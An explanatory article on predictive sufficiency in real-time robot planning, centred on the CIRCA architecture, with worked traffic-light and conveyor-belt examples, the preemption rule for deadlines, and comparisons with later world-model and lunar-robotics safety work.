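# Predictive sufficiency in real-time robot planning: when a world model is good enough to guarantee safe actions

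## Planning, deadlines and the delay between sensing and acting

A robot always acts on sensor readings that are slightly old. A reading has predictive sufficiency when it is enough, together with knowledge of how the surroundings behave, to prove that the conditions for an action will last until the robot has finished acting. David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin introduced the term at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s, in their work on a control system called CIRCA (the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture).

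CIRCA draws on planning, the study of which actions lead to a goal, and real-time computing, the study of whether a given set of tasks will finish on time. The two fields had developed separately. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, *CIRCA*, Musliner wrote that the combined aim was to "do the right thing, by the right time", and he spent much of the thesis explaining why it is hard to do both.

### States, plans and deadlines

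The main test case for CIRCA was a simulated robot arm that stands beside a conveyor belt and packs arriving parts into a box. A state describes the relevant features of this world at one instant, for example that a part lies at the end of the belt, the gripper is empty and the emergency light is off. A transition is a change from one state to another. Some transitions are the robot's own actions, such as picking up the part, while others happen without it, as when another part arrives. The preconditions of an action are the facts that must hold for the action to make sense, so the arm can pick up a part only if one is there and the gripper is free. A planner is a program that searches through possible states and transitions for actions that lead from the present state to a goal, here a box of neatly packed parts. Its world model is the description of states and transitions that it searches.

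The belt keeps moving, so each part lies still at the end only until the next one arrives and pushes it off. Because the parts may be fragile or explosive, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, treat a dropped part as a catastrophic failure. The arrival of the next part therefore sets a hard deadline, a time limit whose violation counts as catastrophic failure. Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing*, a survey from January 1994, distinguish hard deadlines from firm and soft ones. A result is useless after a firm deadline, though little harm follows, and gradually loses its value after a soft one.

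An application's overall deadline determines the deadlines for its component tasks. In Shin and Ramanathan's example, an air-defence system must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. The system therefore has 0.2 seconds to identify the missile and 5 seconds to engage an interceptor, and each of these limits imposes others on the smaller tasks involved.

To show that a robot will meet a hard deadline, an engineer needs the worst-case execution time of every step, the longest that a computation, test or action can take. For the arm, the steps include processing a camera image as well as moving. Average speed is a poor guide to whether a system will meet its deadlines. Shin and Ramanathan compare two ways of sharing six tasks between two processors. One schedule finishes all the work by time 26 but completes one task after its deadline of 16. The other runs until time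 31 but meets every deadline, so a real-time system can use only the second schedule.

Worst-case times are uncertain. Ordinary processors use caches, small stores of recently used data, which raise average speed but make the duration of any single operation harder to predict. Designers usually estimate worst-case times through simulation and testing, and Shin and Ramanathan concede that the real times may rarely exceed these estimates. A proof that a robot will meet its deadlines therefore depends on measured or assumed times.

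### Old plans and old readings

Traditional planners assume a closed world, in which only the robot's own actions change anything, so it doesn't matter how long planning takes. *Predictive sufficiency and the use of stored internal state* (Musliner and Durfee, 1994) uses the example of a driverless vehicle at a red light to show what can go wrong when the world changes on its own. The light turns green, the sensors register the change, and the planner starts to work out the whole route to the destination. If that takes too long, the light will be red again by the time the plan is ready, but the plan's first step will still be to drive into the intersection. Musliner and Durfee call this an inappropriate action because the conditions that justified it no longer hold when the robot carries it out.

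In the 1980s several researchers addressed this problem with reactive systems. The best known is Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture. A reactive system searches ahead little or not at all. It selects an action directly from the current sensor readings, so it responds quickly and its response time varies little.

Some delay remains because computation and movement take time. The sense/act gap is the time between taking a sensor reading and completing the action based on it. During this gap, the robot holds stored information, either in memory or in the signals travelling through its circuits. A reactive robot therefore depends, as a planning robot does, on the prediction that nothing important will change before it has acted, but its program doesn't explicitly represent or check that prediction.

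The roboticist Erann Gat had suggested that stored information, and the predictions that come with it, are useful only at the higher, more abstract levels of a control system. Musliner and Durfee replied that every level has some delay, and that the length of the delay matters rather than the level of abstraction. An old reading of a slow process can still be useful when a much newer reading of a fast one is already useless. Musliner and colleagues add that a robot is under-reactive if its decisions lag behind the world, and over-reactive if it commits to a poor action when it had time to compute a better one.

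Reactive systems of that period ran as fast as they could. Musliner and Durfee describe them as "coincidently real-time", a phrase from earlier work on knowledge-based systems. Such a system has met its deadlines in every scenario that its builders tried, but nobody has proved that it will meet them in others. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a database that answers queries within a few seconds and is commonly called real-time. It fails in an application that needs answers in milliseconds, and its record in the slower setting gave no rigorous way to predict that failure. A robot may fail because of a combination of behaviours, or a variation in its surroundings, that no test included. A faster robot leaves less time for its predictions to go wrong, but its designers still cannot say that the delay between sensing and acting is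 short enough.

Because the world is uncertain, a controller proven safe in a model can still fail. Musliner, Durfee and Shin accept this, writing that CIRCA's guarantees "are only as good as its environment model". They compare a guaranteed controller to an error-correcting protocol for sending data over a network. The protocol corrects only known types of error, takes effort to write and uses bandwidth, but for data on which a space shuttle depends, it is clearly better than sending the message once and hoping it arrives intact. The comparison shows that a partial guarantee has value, but not how closely a given model matches the world.

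### Three ways to combine planning with guaranteed timing

In 1994, Musliner and colleagues sorted existing attempts to combine AI with real-time control into three designs. Their examples come from a hospital intensive care unit, where a separate controller runs each device attached to the patient. If the patient goes into shock, alarms sound and staff lose time working out what has happened. A single intelligent controller could adjust the respirator at once and have a diagnosis ready at the bedside. It would need both reflexes with guaranteed timing and open-ended reasoning about the patient's history and treatment.

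One design puts the AI inside a real-time system, so that all reasoning has to finish by a deadline like any other task. The intensive care controller would have to finish searching for a treatment by a deadline each time the patient's condition changed. But according to Musliner, finding a plan may take several orders of magnitude longer in the worst case than on average. If engineers reserve enough time for the worst case, the processor is idle most of the time, and for systems that learn, the time needed may have no upper limit.

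Designers can respond by restricting the search or by removing it, which leads back to reactive systems. They can also use any-time algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any moment with the best answer so far. An any-time algorithm meets its deadline by sacrificing quality, and the quality of its answer is hard to predict. Musliner demonstrates this with Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. To reach the same precision, the method needed 4 steps for the function e^x − 1 from a starting guess of 1, and 502 steps for e^(25x) − 1 from a starting guess of 20. With the same short time limit, the method would return an answer in both cases, but only the first answer would be good.

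The reverse arrangement embeds real-time reflexes in an AI system. The program deliberates as usual, but certain urgent inputs trigger a response that bypasses deliberation. For example, Hero-Soar, a robot controller built on the Soar cognitive architecture, has special rules whose actions run as soon as their conditions match. This arrangement suits environments where emergencies are rare, but the deliberating part of the program may be unable to reason about the reflexes or change them. A reflex may also start at an unpredictable time, even if its running time is known, because the program must first find the matching rule among all its rules. The duration of that search is hard to bound, especially when the program adds new rules from experience.

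In the cooperative design, the AI and the real-time controller are separate subsystems that run in parallel and exchange messages. The AI reasons about the deadlines that the outside world imposes on the controller, but does not have to meet them itself. Musliner and his co-authors repeatedly describe this AI as "intelligent about real-time", whereas an embedded AI has to be "intelligent in real-time".

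Cooperative systems differ in how much they leave to the AI. In DR/MARUTI, many reflexes run at the same time and the AI adjusts how they combine, for example when one reflex would increase respirator flow and another would reduce it. This requires enough capacity to run every reflex on time. In an aircraft, take-off, cruising and landing require different tasks, and a computer that kept all of them active throughout the flight would waste its capacity or run out of it. CIRCA, at the other end of the range, runs only the reflexes needed for the current phase while the planner prepares the set for the next phase.

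Musliner and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the designs are loose. The Procedural Reasoning System, an AI architecture of the late 1980s, can be either an AI embedded in a real-time system or an AI with embedded reflexes, depending on how its programmers write the procedures.

### How CIRCA divides the work

CIRCA has three components. The AI subsystem, a slow planner, holds the world model, breaks a long-term goal into shorter ones, and works out which reactions the robot will need for the next of them. The Scheduler then checks whether the robot has the sensing, computing and motor capacity to perform those reactions as often as the plan requires. If it does, the Scheduler arranges them in a repeating timetable. The real-time subsystem runs only this timetable, on its own processor.

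Each entry in the timetable is a test-action pair, made up of a test and an action to perform if the test is true. Musliner and colleagues give an example that CIRCA generated for the conveyor arm. The test is whether the gripper is holding a rectangular part, and the action is to place the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5. The planner calculated that the pair must run at least once every 11.2 seconds for the arm to deal with each part before the next one arrives. Messages to and from the planner also have their own entries, so an incoming message cannot delay a reaction needed for safety.

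If the reactions do not all fit, the Scheduler reports this to the planner, which must compromise, for example by slowing the conveyor belt or dropping a less important reaction from the guaranteed list. To guide this choice, CIRCA separates goals into two classes. It tries to guarantee control-level goals, such as keeping parts from falling off the belt, and pursues task-level goals, such as packing the parts in the box, as time allows. If the emergency light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm may leave the part on a nearby table and press the emergency button.

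Worst-case scheduling still wastes time, since most reactions finish sooner than their longest possible time and many tests come out false. CIRCA uses some of the leftover time to run a second list of reactions that are desirable but not guaranteed.

When a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the robot has no method for packing it, and finding one may take a long and unpredictable time. The real-time subsystem has the arm stack the part on the table, notifies the planner, and goes on clearing the belt and checking the emergency light while the planner searches for as long as necessary. Once the Scheduler has turned the new plan into a timetable, the real-time subsystem loads it and switches over when the robot is in a state that both the old and new plans can handle.

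In CIRCA, every plan must both reach its short-term goal and keep the robot safe indefinitely afterwards, because nobody knows when the next plan will be ready. A mobile robot that travels down a hallway under one plan and through a doorway under the next can meet this requirement by stopping in between. Musliner's thesis states explicitly that the environment must allow some such way of stalling. If the robot can stay safe only by watching for every possible danger all the time, CIRCA's planner cannot choose a smaller set of reactions, so it is of no use.

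Even a schedule that meets every deadline leaves a sense/act gap, so a condition that was true when the robot tested it can become false before the robot finishes acting. Up to 2.7 seconds pass between the start of the test for a rectangular part and the end of the action. The planner in the 1993 version of CIRCA did not check for this problem. Musliner left it to the human designer to ensure that the sensor readings had predictive sufficiency wherever an inappropriate action could do harm. The version that Musliner and Durfee described in 1994 made that check part of planning.

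## What predictive sufficiency means

In 1994, Musliner and Durfee added a check to CIRCA that compares how long a robot can be certain a condition will last with how long its action depends on that condition. If the robot can't be certain the condition will last until the action is complete, the planner rejects the action.

### From a reading to an action

Musliner and Durfee divide every control decision into four steps: observe, interpret, predict and select. The robot takes a sensor reading and works out what was true at that moment. It uses this, and what it knows about how its surroundings change, to predict what will be true over a later period. It then selects an action that suits the prediction.

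The notation K(p[t1], t2) means that the system knows at time t2 that the proposition p holds at time t1. Suppose a camera photographs a traffic light at noon and the computer takes half a second to recognise that it is green. Half a second after noon, the system knows that the light was green at noon, but it doesn't yet know whether the light is still green. A faster processor would shorten the delay, but interpreting a sensor reading can only give knowledge of the past.

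Prediction lets a system know facts about a span of time. K(q[a, b], t) means that the system knows at time t that q holds continuously from time a to time b. This span is the interval of predictive sufficiency for q. Each proposition has its own interval, so one reading can establish one fact for a minute and another for a fraction of a second.

An action needs certain propositions to hold at certain times. The observation is sufficient if the robot can predict from it that each proposition will hold throughout the time the action needs it. If the action needs r from time c to time d, the robot must be able to predict r over an interval from a to b, where a is no later than c and b is no earlier than d. A robot arm needs a part to stay on the belt only until the gripper has closed around it, while a vehicle needs a traffic light to stay safe until it has left the intersection. The definition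 covers conditions that an action needs for only part of its duration, but the 1994 version of CIRCA could check only conditions that an action needs from start to finish.

Computation uses up part of the interval, because the robot's evidence dates from the sensor reading, not from when it finishes computing. The check therefore uses the worst-case execution time of sensing and acting together.

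### The traffic light

Musliner and Durfee's main example is a vehicle waiting to cross an intersection. In its world model, the light stays red for at least 60 seconds, then green for at least 25, then yellow for at least 5, and then turns red again. Sensing the colour and crossing together take at most 3 seconds. The vehicle is allowed in the intersection on green or yellow but not on red.

The vehicle can detect that a light is green, but not how long it has been green. The planner therefore assumes the worst case, in which the light turns yellow just as the vehicle starts to cross. Yellow lasts at least 5 seconds, so the vehicle reaches the other side with at least 2 seconds to spare. A single observation of green thus gives a 5-second interval of predictive sufficiency for the proposition "it is safe to cross", and the planner accepts the action.

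This proof doesn't use the 25-second duration of green. It relies on yellow always coming between green and red, so it would also work for a light that might stay green for only one second. The choice of proposition matters more than the duration. If the vehicle needed the light to stay green, seeing green once would not guarantee that, because the light might change immediately.

When the vehicle detects a yellow light, crossing is safe at that moment, but the next colour is red. The reading doesn't show how much of the 5 seconds has already passed, and in the worst case all of it has, so the planner rejects crossing on yellow. Musliner and Durfee point out that CIRCA has derived a rule of thumb that drivers use, which is to cross if the light is green but not to start if it is yellow.

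Musliner and Durfee's definitions also apply to a slower vehicle, a case they do not consider. Suppose that sensing and crossing took 6 seconds. Seeing green once guarantees only 5 seconds before the light turns red, so the planner would have to reject crossing on green as well. But suppose the vehicle also checks the light every 2 seconds, and that it saw red at one check and green at the next. The light must have turned green within the last 2 seconds. Green and yellow together last at least 30 seconds, so the light will not turn red for at least another 28. The vehicle can cross, and could wait up to 22 seconds before starting and still finish in time.

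The sensor detects the same colour in both cases, but the remembered red light distinguishes them. This calculation follows a rule from the 1994 paper. If a condition always lasts for some minimum time, and the robot sees that it has begun since the previous check, the condition will continue for at least that minimum minus the time between checks. The rule would even allow the original, faster vehicle to cross on some yellow lights. If it checked every second and saw that the light had changed from green to yellow, it would have at least 4 seconds left and would need only 3.

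### Sensors at the doors

An inappropriate action can be harmless or catastrophic. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a controller that sets off explosives to demolish a building. The controller first checks sensors on the doors to make sure nobody is inside, but someone could walk in between that check and the explosion. Faster sensors would make this less likely but could not rule it out, because a person standing at the door can enter at any moment.

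They solve this by placing a ring of sensors several metres from the building. Anyone who wants to enter must cross the ring and then cover the remaining distance. So if the sensors show that nobody has crossed the ring, nobody can enter the building in the next K seconds, where K is the distance from the ring to the building divided by the fastest speed a person can run. If that speed is 10 metres per second, a ring 10 metres out gives one second. If checking the sensors and setting off the charges can take 2 seconds, the ring must be at least 20 metres out.

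The sensors at the ring don't need to be better than the ones on the doors. They give a useful interval because of where they stand and because there is a limit to how fast people can move. Similarly, predictive sufficiency at the traffic light depends on the shortest possible yellow. Such minimum times must come from experience or from the physics of the situation. The argument about the ring also assumes that the building and the ground inside the ring were empty at the start, which the ring alone cannot establish.

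### A robot that never acts

A robot that never acts passes the test, because it never acts inappropriately. Musliner and Durfee note that their traffic-light proof does not specify how often the vehicle checks the light. A vehicle that never checked would still pass, even though it would wait at the intersection forever.

This is acceptable if the vehicle has no deadline for reaching its destination, but not for the conveyor arm described earlier, because a part falls off the belt if the arm does nothing. When there is a hard deadline, the planner must therefore show both that every action will be appropriate and that the robot will check its sensors often enough to act in time.

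### How long stored information stays useful

The remembered red light bears on a dispute from the early 1990s about whether robots should store information at all. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, traced the difficulties with robot memory to the predictions implicit in it. A robot that has stored the fact that a door is open acts as if the door will still be open when it gets there. Gat concluded that a robot should store information only about predictable aspects of its surroundings, and wrote that one way to do this was to keep the information at a high level of abstraction. The robot could use this information to guide its actions but still needed fresh local readings for immediate control.

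This is milder than the view Musliner and Durfee attributed to him when they replied that the length of the delay matters, not the level of abstraction. Both sides held that stored information is only as useful as the predictions it supports, but they differed over how to recognise a good prediction. Abstraction is a reasonable guide because abstract facts, such as the layout of a building, tend to change slowly. It fails for abstract facts that change quickly and for simple facts that last. For example, the colour of a lamp is about as simple as a sensor reading can be, yet after seeing the lamp change, the slower vehicle could rely on that observation for 28 seconds.

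Gat's later advice is close to this position. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes robots that steer by ultrasonic sensors and sometimes hit a wall because the sound bounces off it at an angle and never returns to the sensor. Memory would help, because the robot could assume that a wall it detected recently is probably still there. Gat still recommended that the lowest layer of a control system avoid stored information where possible, apart from filters that smooth sensor readings. Anything else the layer stored should expire after a fixed maximum time.

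An expiry time limits how long a robot can act on a false memory, but the memory can still become false before it expires. To prevent that, the designer needs to know how long the stored fact is guaranteed to remain true. If the expiry time is no longer than this interval of predictive sufficiency, the robot discards each memory before it can become false.

Knowing the interval also means the robot doesn't have to repeat a reading until the interval ends. Musliner and Durfee were looking for ways to have CIRCA reuse readings this way. They saw this as a reason to drop the assumption that a shorter delay between sensing and acting is always better. A robot with few sensors can check slow processes rarely and use the time it saves to check fast ones.

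### What it means for a machine to know something

The K in Musliner and Durfee's notation stands for knowledge, and they hoped to connect their approach with earlier proofs about what machines know. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) defined knowledge as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. On this definition, a machine knows a fact if the fact is true whenever the machine is in its current state. The machine does not have to store a sentence expressing the fact or derive one by reasoning.

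For example, suppose the vehicle at the intersection has a single switch, which turns on when the camera sees green and off less than 5 seconds after the camera took the picture. The light is always green or yellow while the switch is on, so the switch's state is enough to guarantee that the light isn't red, even though nothing inside the vehicle describes traffic lights. CIRCA works similarly, in that the planner does the reasoning in advance and the real-time subsystem runs only a test and an action.

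Rosenschein and Kaelbling showed how to analyse such knowledge in digital circuits, starting from individual gates and delays. They also introduced Rex, a language for building machines with provable properties of this kind. In the same year, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986) that the properties of such knowledge depend subtly on what one assumes about the system. For example, if yellow can last as little as 3 seconds, the switch may still be on when the light is red, so the machine never had the knowledge its designer attributed to it.

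Musliner and Durfee wanted a full theory of how a system's internal state, its predictions and the world correspond. Such a theory would tell designers when and how a robot can safely use stored information. In 1994 they described their work as a first step towards it.

### Accuracy and other kinds of sufficiency

Predictive sufficiency differs from predictive accuracy, which measures how often predictions come true. Suppose green lasts exactly 25 seconds and yellow exactly 5. If the vehicle that needs 6 seconds to cross looks at the light at a random moment during green, it will finish crossing before red unless it looked in the last second of green. The prediction "I can cross safely" is therefore correct 96 percent of the time. It is still insufficient to permit the crossing, because a single reading of the light cannot exclude the other 4 percent of cases. A sufficient prediction can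 also be very imprecise. The faster vehicle can cross safely without being able to predict when the light will change.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. Its close counterpart in planning under uncertainty is the belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world based on everything the robot has seen and done. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that a robot with an exact belief state has all the information it needs to predict future observations and choose the best action, provided it also knows how the world changes, what its sensors will report and what each outcome is worth.

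A belief state can keep all the relevant information and still not be enough to guarantee a safe action. For example, if it correctly assigns a probability of one half to the light being red, it is impossible to prove that crossing is safe. Conversely, seeing a green light once is predictively sufficient for a 3-second crossing, even if the vehicle has discarded everything else it has seen.

Kim himself uses the term "predictive sufficiency" in another sense. He studies learned world models, which are trained from data and compress a robot's past observations into an internal summary called a latent state. In his sense, a latent state has predictive sufficiency if it supports forecasts of future observations. Control sufficiency requires the latent state to preserve every distinction that matters for choosing an action, and Kim points out that a state can have predictive sufficiency without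 control sufficiency. Suppose a scanner at the start of a conveyor belt identifies explosive parts, which look like all the others to a camera further along. A model can discard the scan result and still predict every later camera image perfectly, but the robot arm needs that result to distinguish the parts it must not drop. Neither of Kim's properties requires proof that a condition will last until the robot has finished acting.

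Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) give a definition closer to Musliner and Durfee's. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, they ask how little a robot can remember and still do its task. They suppose that the robot sorts everything it has experienced so far into classes and labels each class. The labelling is sufficient if the current label, the next action and the next sensor reading together always determine the next label. The robot can then forget its full history and keep only the label.

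In one of their examples, an observer follows a robot through a ring of regions separated by red and green gates, and wants to know whether the robot has kept going the same way round. Every region has one gate of each colour, so a robot that does this passes red and green gates alternately. The observer must remember the colour of the last gate as well as whether the pattern has held, because a green gate continues the pattern after a red gate but breaks it after another green one. The labels "yes" and "no" are therefore not sufficient. Four labels are enough: no gate yet, last gate red, last gate green, and pattern broken.

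As in CIRCA, prediction must be certain rather than probable. But Sakcak and colleagues divide time into numbered stages without specifying how long a stage lasts, so their definition cannot be used to show that a light will stay yellow until a vehicle has crossed. They list continuous time as a possible extension. Their definition also has a trivial case, similar to the robot that never acts. A robot that gives every history the same label remembers nothing, yet its labelling is sufficient because the next label is always the same. Sakcak and colleagues deal with this by first fixing the distinctions the task requires and then looking for the smallest sufficient labelling that preserves them.

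### A guarantee for irreversible actions on the Moon

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (November 2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues proved a safety theorem that assumes the same kind of prediction. Their simulated rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base with no crew. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the plans, and a separate program decides whether to carry out each step. The program allows a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false. It allows an irreversible action, such as removing a module from a powered unit, only after measurements have confirmed every precondition.

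According to the theorem, every precondition of an irreversible action is true when the rover starts that action, no matter how bad the plan is or how wrong the base's inventory records are. The proof follows the rover's stored knowledge step by step. Only measurements can change this knowledge, not the planner's claims, so it stays correct if the measurements are correct. In 21,000 simulated missions with correct sensor readings, the program never started an irreversible action with a false precondition. A comparison rule that allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false started such an action in about 7 percent of missions.

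Huang and colleagues also assume that nothing external changes between the rover's reading of the equipment data and the start of its next action. Musliner and Durfee would require proof of this, based on how quickly the equipment can change. The assumption covers much longer periods for facts outside the equipment data, because only the rover's own actions can change them. For example, the rover must know that the destination is empty before handing over cargo. Its reading may be several minutes old by then, but is still valid because nobody else at the simulated base moves anything. A second rover could make the reading out of date at any time.

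The theorem also assumes that the sensors are correct, which the tests measured. In the full simulation of the rover, 40 of 5,537 sensor values were wrong, or 0.72 percent. In separate simulated missions, hazardous actions appeared only when Huang and colleagues raised the error rate to 5 percent, and then in 2 of 1,000 missions. These figures do not measure how often equipment might change between a reading and an action.

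Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock while the foundation model was working, which took a median of 16.1 seconds per call. They argue that the theorem holds however long the model takes. This is right for the equipment data, because the rover reads that data again after the model has answered and just before it acts, so a slow model doesn't make the last reading any older.

But the theorem covers only the moment an action starts. A vehicle following the same rule could enter the intersection on a yellow light, because crossing is still safe at that moment, and be caught there when the light turned red. On the Moon, a similar problem could arise if power returned while the arm was removing a module from an unpowered unit. Removal counts as reversible while the unit is unpowered, but it permanently damages the connector if the unit is powered. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues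 would need to know the shortest time a unit stays unpowered and the longest time the arm can take to remove a module.

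## How a planner proves that its actions will come in time

CIRCA's world model includes the shortest time in which the surroundings can change and the longest time the robot might take to respond. The planner compares them to prove that a set of reactions will keep the robot safe. Musliner and colleagues designed the model to cover everything that could happen, however unlikely, because including a state that never occurs only adds planning work, while omitting one that does occur may leave the robot with no reaction ready.

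### Three kinds of change

One state in the model represents failure, such as dropping a part or leaving the emergency light unanswered for too long. The features of every other state include any process under way, such as "arm moving" while the arm travels towards the box. The model stays in that state until the arm arrives or something else changes.

Three kinds of transition link the states. An event transition is an outside change that can happen at any moment, such as the emergency light coming on. A temporal transition is a change that takes some time to develop, such as a waiting part falling off the belt. An action transition is something the robot does. Each transition has a minimum delay, the time that must pass in a state before the change can happen, and a maximum delay, the longest time that can pass before it happens.

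| Transition | Minimum delay | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Zero | No limit |
| Temporal | More than zero | No limit |
| Action | Shortest execution time | Period plus worst-case execution time |

Events and temporal transitions have no maximum delay, so they may never happen. The planner therefore can't rely on them to keep the robot safe. If the belt sometimes stops by itself, for example, the planner must still prepare for the case where it keeps moving.

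The maximum delay of an action depends on its period, the longest time the timetable allows between one run of its test-action pair and the next. In the worst case, the world changes just after the robot takes a sensor reading, so the robot does not detect the change until the test runs again, one full period later. The test and action then take as long as they can, and the action has no effect on the world until its end. The maximum delay is therefore P + C, where P is the period and C is the worst-case execution time of the test and action together.

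### Keeping failure out of reach

Musliner and colleagues prove safety using sets of states. A set is event-closed if no event can take the world out of it. It is safe if, in addition, no event leads from it directly to failure. But a robot in a safe set can still fail by waiting too long, because a temporal transition may lead to failure. A safe set is safely-controlled if no temporal transition leads to failure or out of the set. If the robot's own actions also stay within the set, the modelled world can never leave it.

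A simplified version of the conveyor task has two states apart from failure: the end of the belt is empty, or a part is waiting there. The arrival of a part is an event that leads from the first state to the second. No event leads anywhere else, so the two states form a safe set. They do not yet form a safely-controlled set, because a waiting part will eventually fall off the belt.

The planner solves this by preemption, which means making sure that a protective action always finishes before the dangerous change can occur. If the dangerous change has a minimum delay of d, the rule is:

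P + C < d

When an action satisfies this rule, the dangerous transition can never happen, so the planner deletes it from the model. It also deletes any state that the world can no longer reach, along with the transitions that start there. If the failure state is among the deleted states, the remaining states are safely-controlled.

An event has a minimum delay of zero, so nothing can preempt it. Neither CIRCA nor any other system can guarantee safety in a world where an event can cause failure instantly. The proof also assumes that every test and action succeeds. If a gripper sometimes misses, the designer would need to know that a certain number of attempts is always enough, and C would have to include the time for all of them.

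### How often to check the conveyor

Musliner and Durfee apply the rule to a belt on which a part stays for at least 10 seconds before the next one can push it off. Picking up the part takes 3 seconds. The robot could detect every part by checking the belt once every 10 seconds, but it also needs time to pick the part up. The rule gives P + 3 < 10, so P, the interval between checks, must be less than 7 seconds.

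Suppose a part could fall to the floor 10 seconds after it arrives, and the robot takes 3 seconds to check for the part and grip it. If the robot checks every 6 seconds and the part arrives just after a check, the next check starts 6 seconds later and the part is in the gripper after 9 seconds, with 1 second to spare. If the robot checks every 8 seconds, it might not grip the part until 11 seconds after it arrived, which could be too late.

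Predictive sufficiency gives the same result, by the rule that let the slower vehicle rely on a remembered red light. A part that was missing at one check and present at the next will stay for at least another 10 − P seconds. The robot needs 3 seconds, so P must again be less than 7. Here the single condition P < 7 shows both that the part will still be there when the arm reaches for it and that the arm will reach it in time.

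The two requirements can differ, as they did at the traffic light, where a vehicle that never moved was safe. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) revised the model to combine them in a single test by counting the result of any inappropriate action as failure. A planner that makes failure unreachable then also rules out inappropriate actions. If a temporal transition could make an action inappropriate, the planner can preempt the transition. If an event could do so, the planner has to choose a different action or avoid the state.

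### Searching for a plan

CIRCA generates states and chooses actions at the same time. If it first listed every possible state and then looked for actions that make the dangerous ones unreachable, the list would grow exponentially with the number of features. Most of that work would be wasted, since one well-chosen action can make a large part of the list unreachable.

The planner starts from the states in which the robot might begin. For each state, it works out which events and temporal transitions could occur, adds any new states they lead to, and then chooses an action. If no temporal transition leads from the state to failure, any available action is acceptable, including doing nothing. Otherwise, the planner considers only actions fast enough to preempt the failure. It looks a few steps ahead to judge which acceptable action leads to the best states, and keeps the others in reserve.

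If a state has no acceptable action left, the planner backtracks, undoing its most recent choice and trying an alternative. It also backtracks if its actions form a loop with no outside change in between. Suppose the arm stops moving when the emergency light comes on, and the plan then restarts it. The world is back in an earlier state, where the model allows 30 seconds to respond to the light, but some of that time has already passed. CIRCA can't determine how many times the robot has gone around such a loop, so it forbids them.

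The search for safe actions ends when the planner has dealt with every reachable state and none leads to failure. The plan must also make the robot's other goals possible, such as packing the parts into the box. The standard for these goals is much lower, because the planner counts a goal as achieved if at least one reachable state satisfies it. The planner can therefore prove that the robot will never drop a part without proving that it will ever pack one. If the planner can't find a plan that makes all these goals possible, it can use the best safe plan found so far.

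The planner then shortens the tests. In one plan, the robot had to press the emergency button in four different states, each described by eleven features. Checking all eleven would take too long. The planner found that it could distinguish these states from all the other reachable ones by checking only that the emergency light was on and the gripper was free. It dropped the check that the arm was free, although pressing the button requires this, because the arm was free in every reachable state that passed the shorter test. The shorter test can therefore fail if the planner's list of reachable states is incomplete.

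Once the planner knows what to test, it chooses sensors and adds up the worst-case times. If a test takes so long that the action can't preempt the failure even when the test runs continuously, the planner has to find other sensors or another action. Otherwise, it gives each test-action pair a period that satisfies the preemption rule and passes the pairs to the Scheduler.

### Several actions with one deadline

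Assigning periods is harder when several actions share a deadline. If the emergency light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must stop, put the part on the table and press the button within 30 seconds. The light stays on after the first two actions, so the 30 seconds keep running. Each action may have to wait a full period for its turn. The arm is guaranteed to finish in time only if the periods and worst-case execution times of all three actions add up to less than 30 seconds.

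This limits the sum of the periods but doesn't determine each one. Musliner and colleagues first subtracted the execution times from the deadline, then divided the remaining time among the tasks in proportion to their lengths. They chose this rule to keep short tasks from waiting unnecessarily long and long tasks from taking up too much processor time.

They illustrate the problem with this rule using two tasks that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and must both finish within 500 milliseconds. Together the tasks take 110 milliseconds, which leaves 390 to divide. The short task receives one eleventh of this, so its period is about 35 milliseconds. But no timetable can satisfy these periods, because CIRCA can't interrupt a task once it has started. Whenever the long task runs, it occupies the processor for 100 milliseconds and the short task misses its turn.

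The solution is to make every period at least as long as the longest task. Each of the two periods gets 100 milliseconds plus a share of the remaining 190, divided in the same proportion as before, which makes them about 117 and 272 milliseconds long. The real-time subsystem can then alternate between the two tasks, running each once every 110 milliseconds. Even if each task had to wait for its full period, the chain would finish in 499 milliseconds.

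In plans with more tasks, this still gave some short tasks periods that were too short. Musliner and colleagues got the best results for the robot arm when they initially set each period to 1.2 times the length of the longest task, though they tried only a few problems. This factor is a rule of thumb, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the Scheduler still has to find a timetable that satisfies every period.

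The Scheduler simulates a processor that always runs the available task with the nearest deadline. It then searches the simulated sequence for a section that the robot can repeat forever without exceeding any task's period.

### When there is no timetable

If the Scheduler finds no timetable, the planner first looks for a different set of actions. If none works, it can change the task, for example by dividing a long-term goal into different short-term goals that need fewer reactions at once.

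A planner may also be able to slow the process that sets the deadline. In Musliner and Durfee's example, parts lie 10 inches apart on a belt that moves at 1 inch per second, so each part stays for at least 10 seconds. At half that speed, each part would stay for at least 20 seconds. With the arm working no faster, the robot could then check at any interval under 17 seconds instead of 7, which would leave the arm much more time for other tasks.

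The remaining option is to leave some goals unguaranteed. If CIRCA can't guarantee any goals, it works like an ordinary reactive system. The planner can at least identify which guarantees it has given up. But the 1995 version could label goals only as critical or not critical. It also had no information about how likely each failure was, which would have helped it choose which goals to guarantee.

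A robot may have the capacity for its task even if the Scheduler fails to find a timetable. Musliner and colleagues called the Scheduler the system's weak link because its method was so simple, and they expected a better method to find timetables for more plans.

### The first prototype

An early prototype of CIRCA steered a Hero mobile robot through hallways. The version Musliner and colleagues described in 1995 controlled a simulated Puma robot arm at the conveyor. The simulation reproduced the arm's movements correctly, but the real-time subsystem ran on an ordinary UNIX computer, which could not strictly enforce the timetable. The prototype therefore showed that the planner could produce such proofs, but it could not guarantee the timing they assumed. Its developers were moving it to MARUTI, an operating system built for guaranteed timing.

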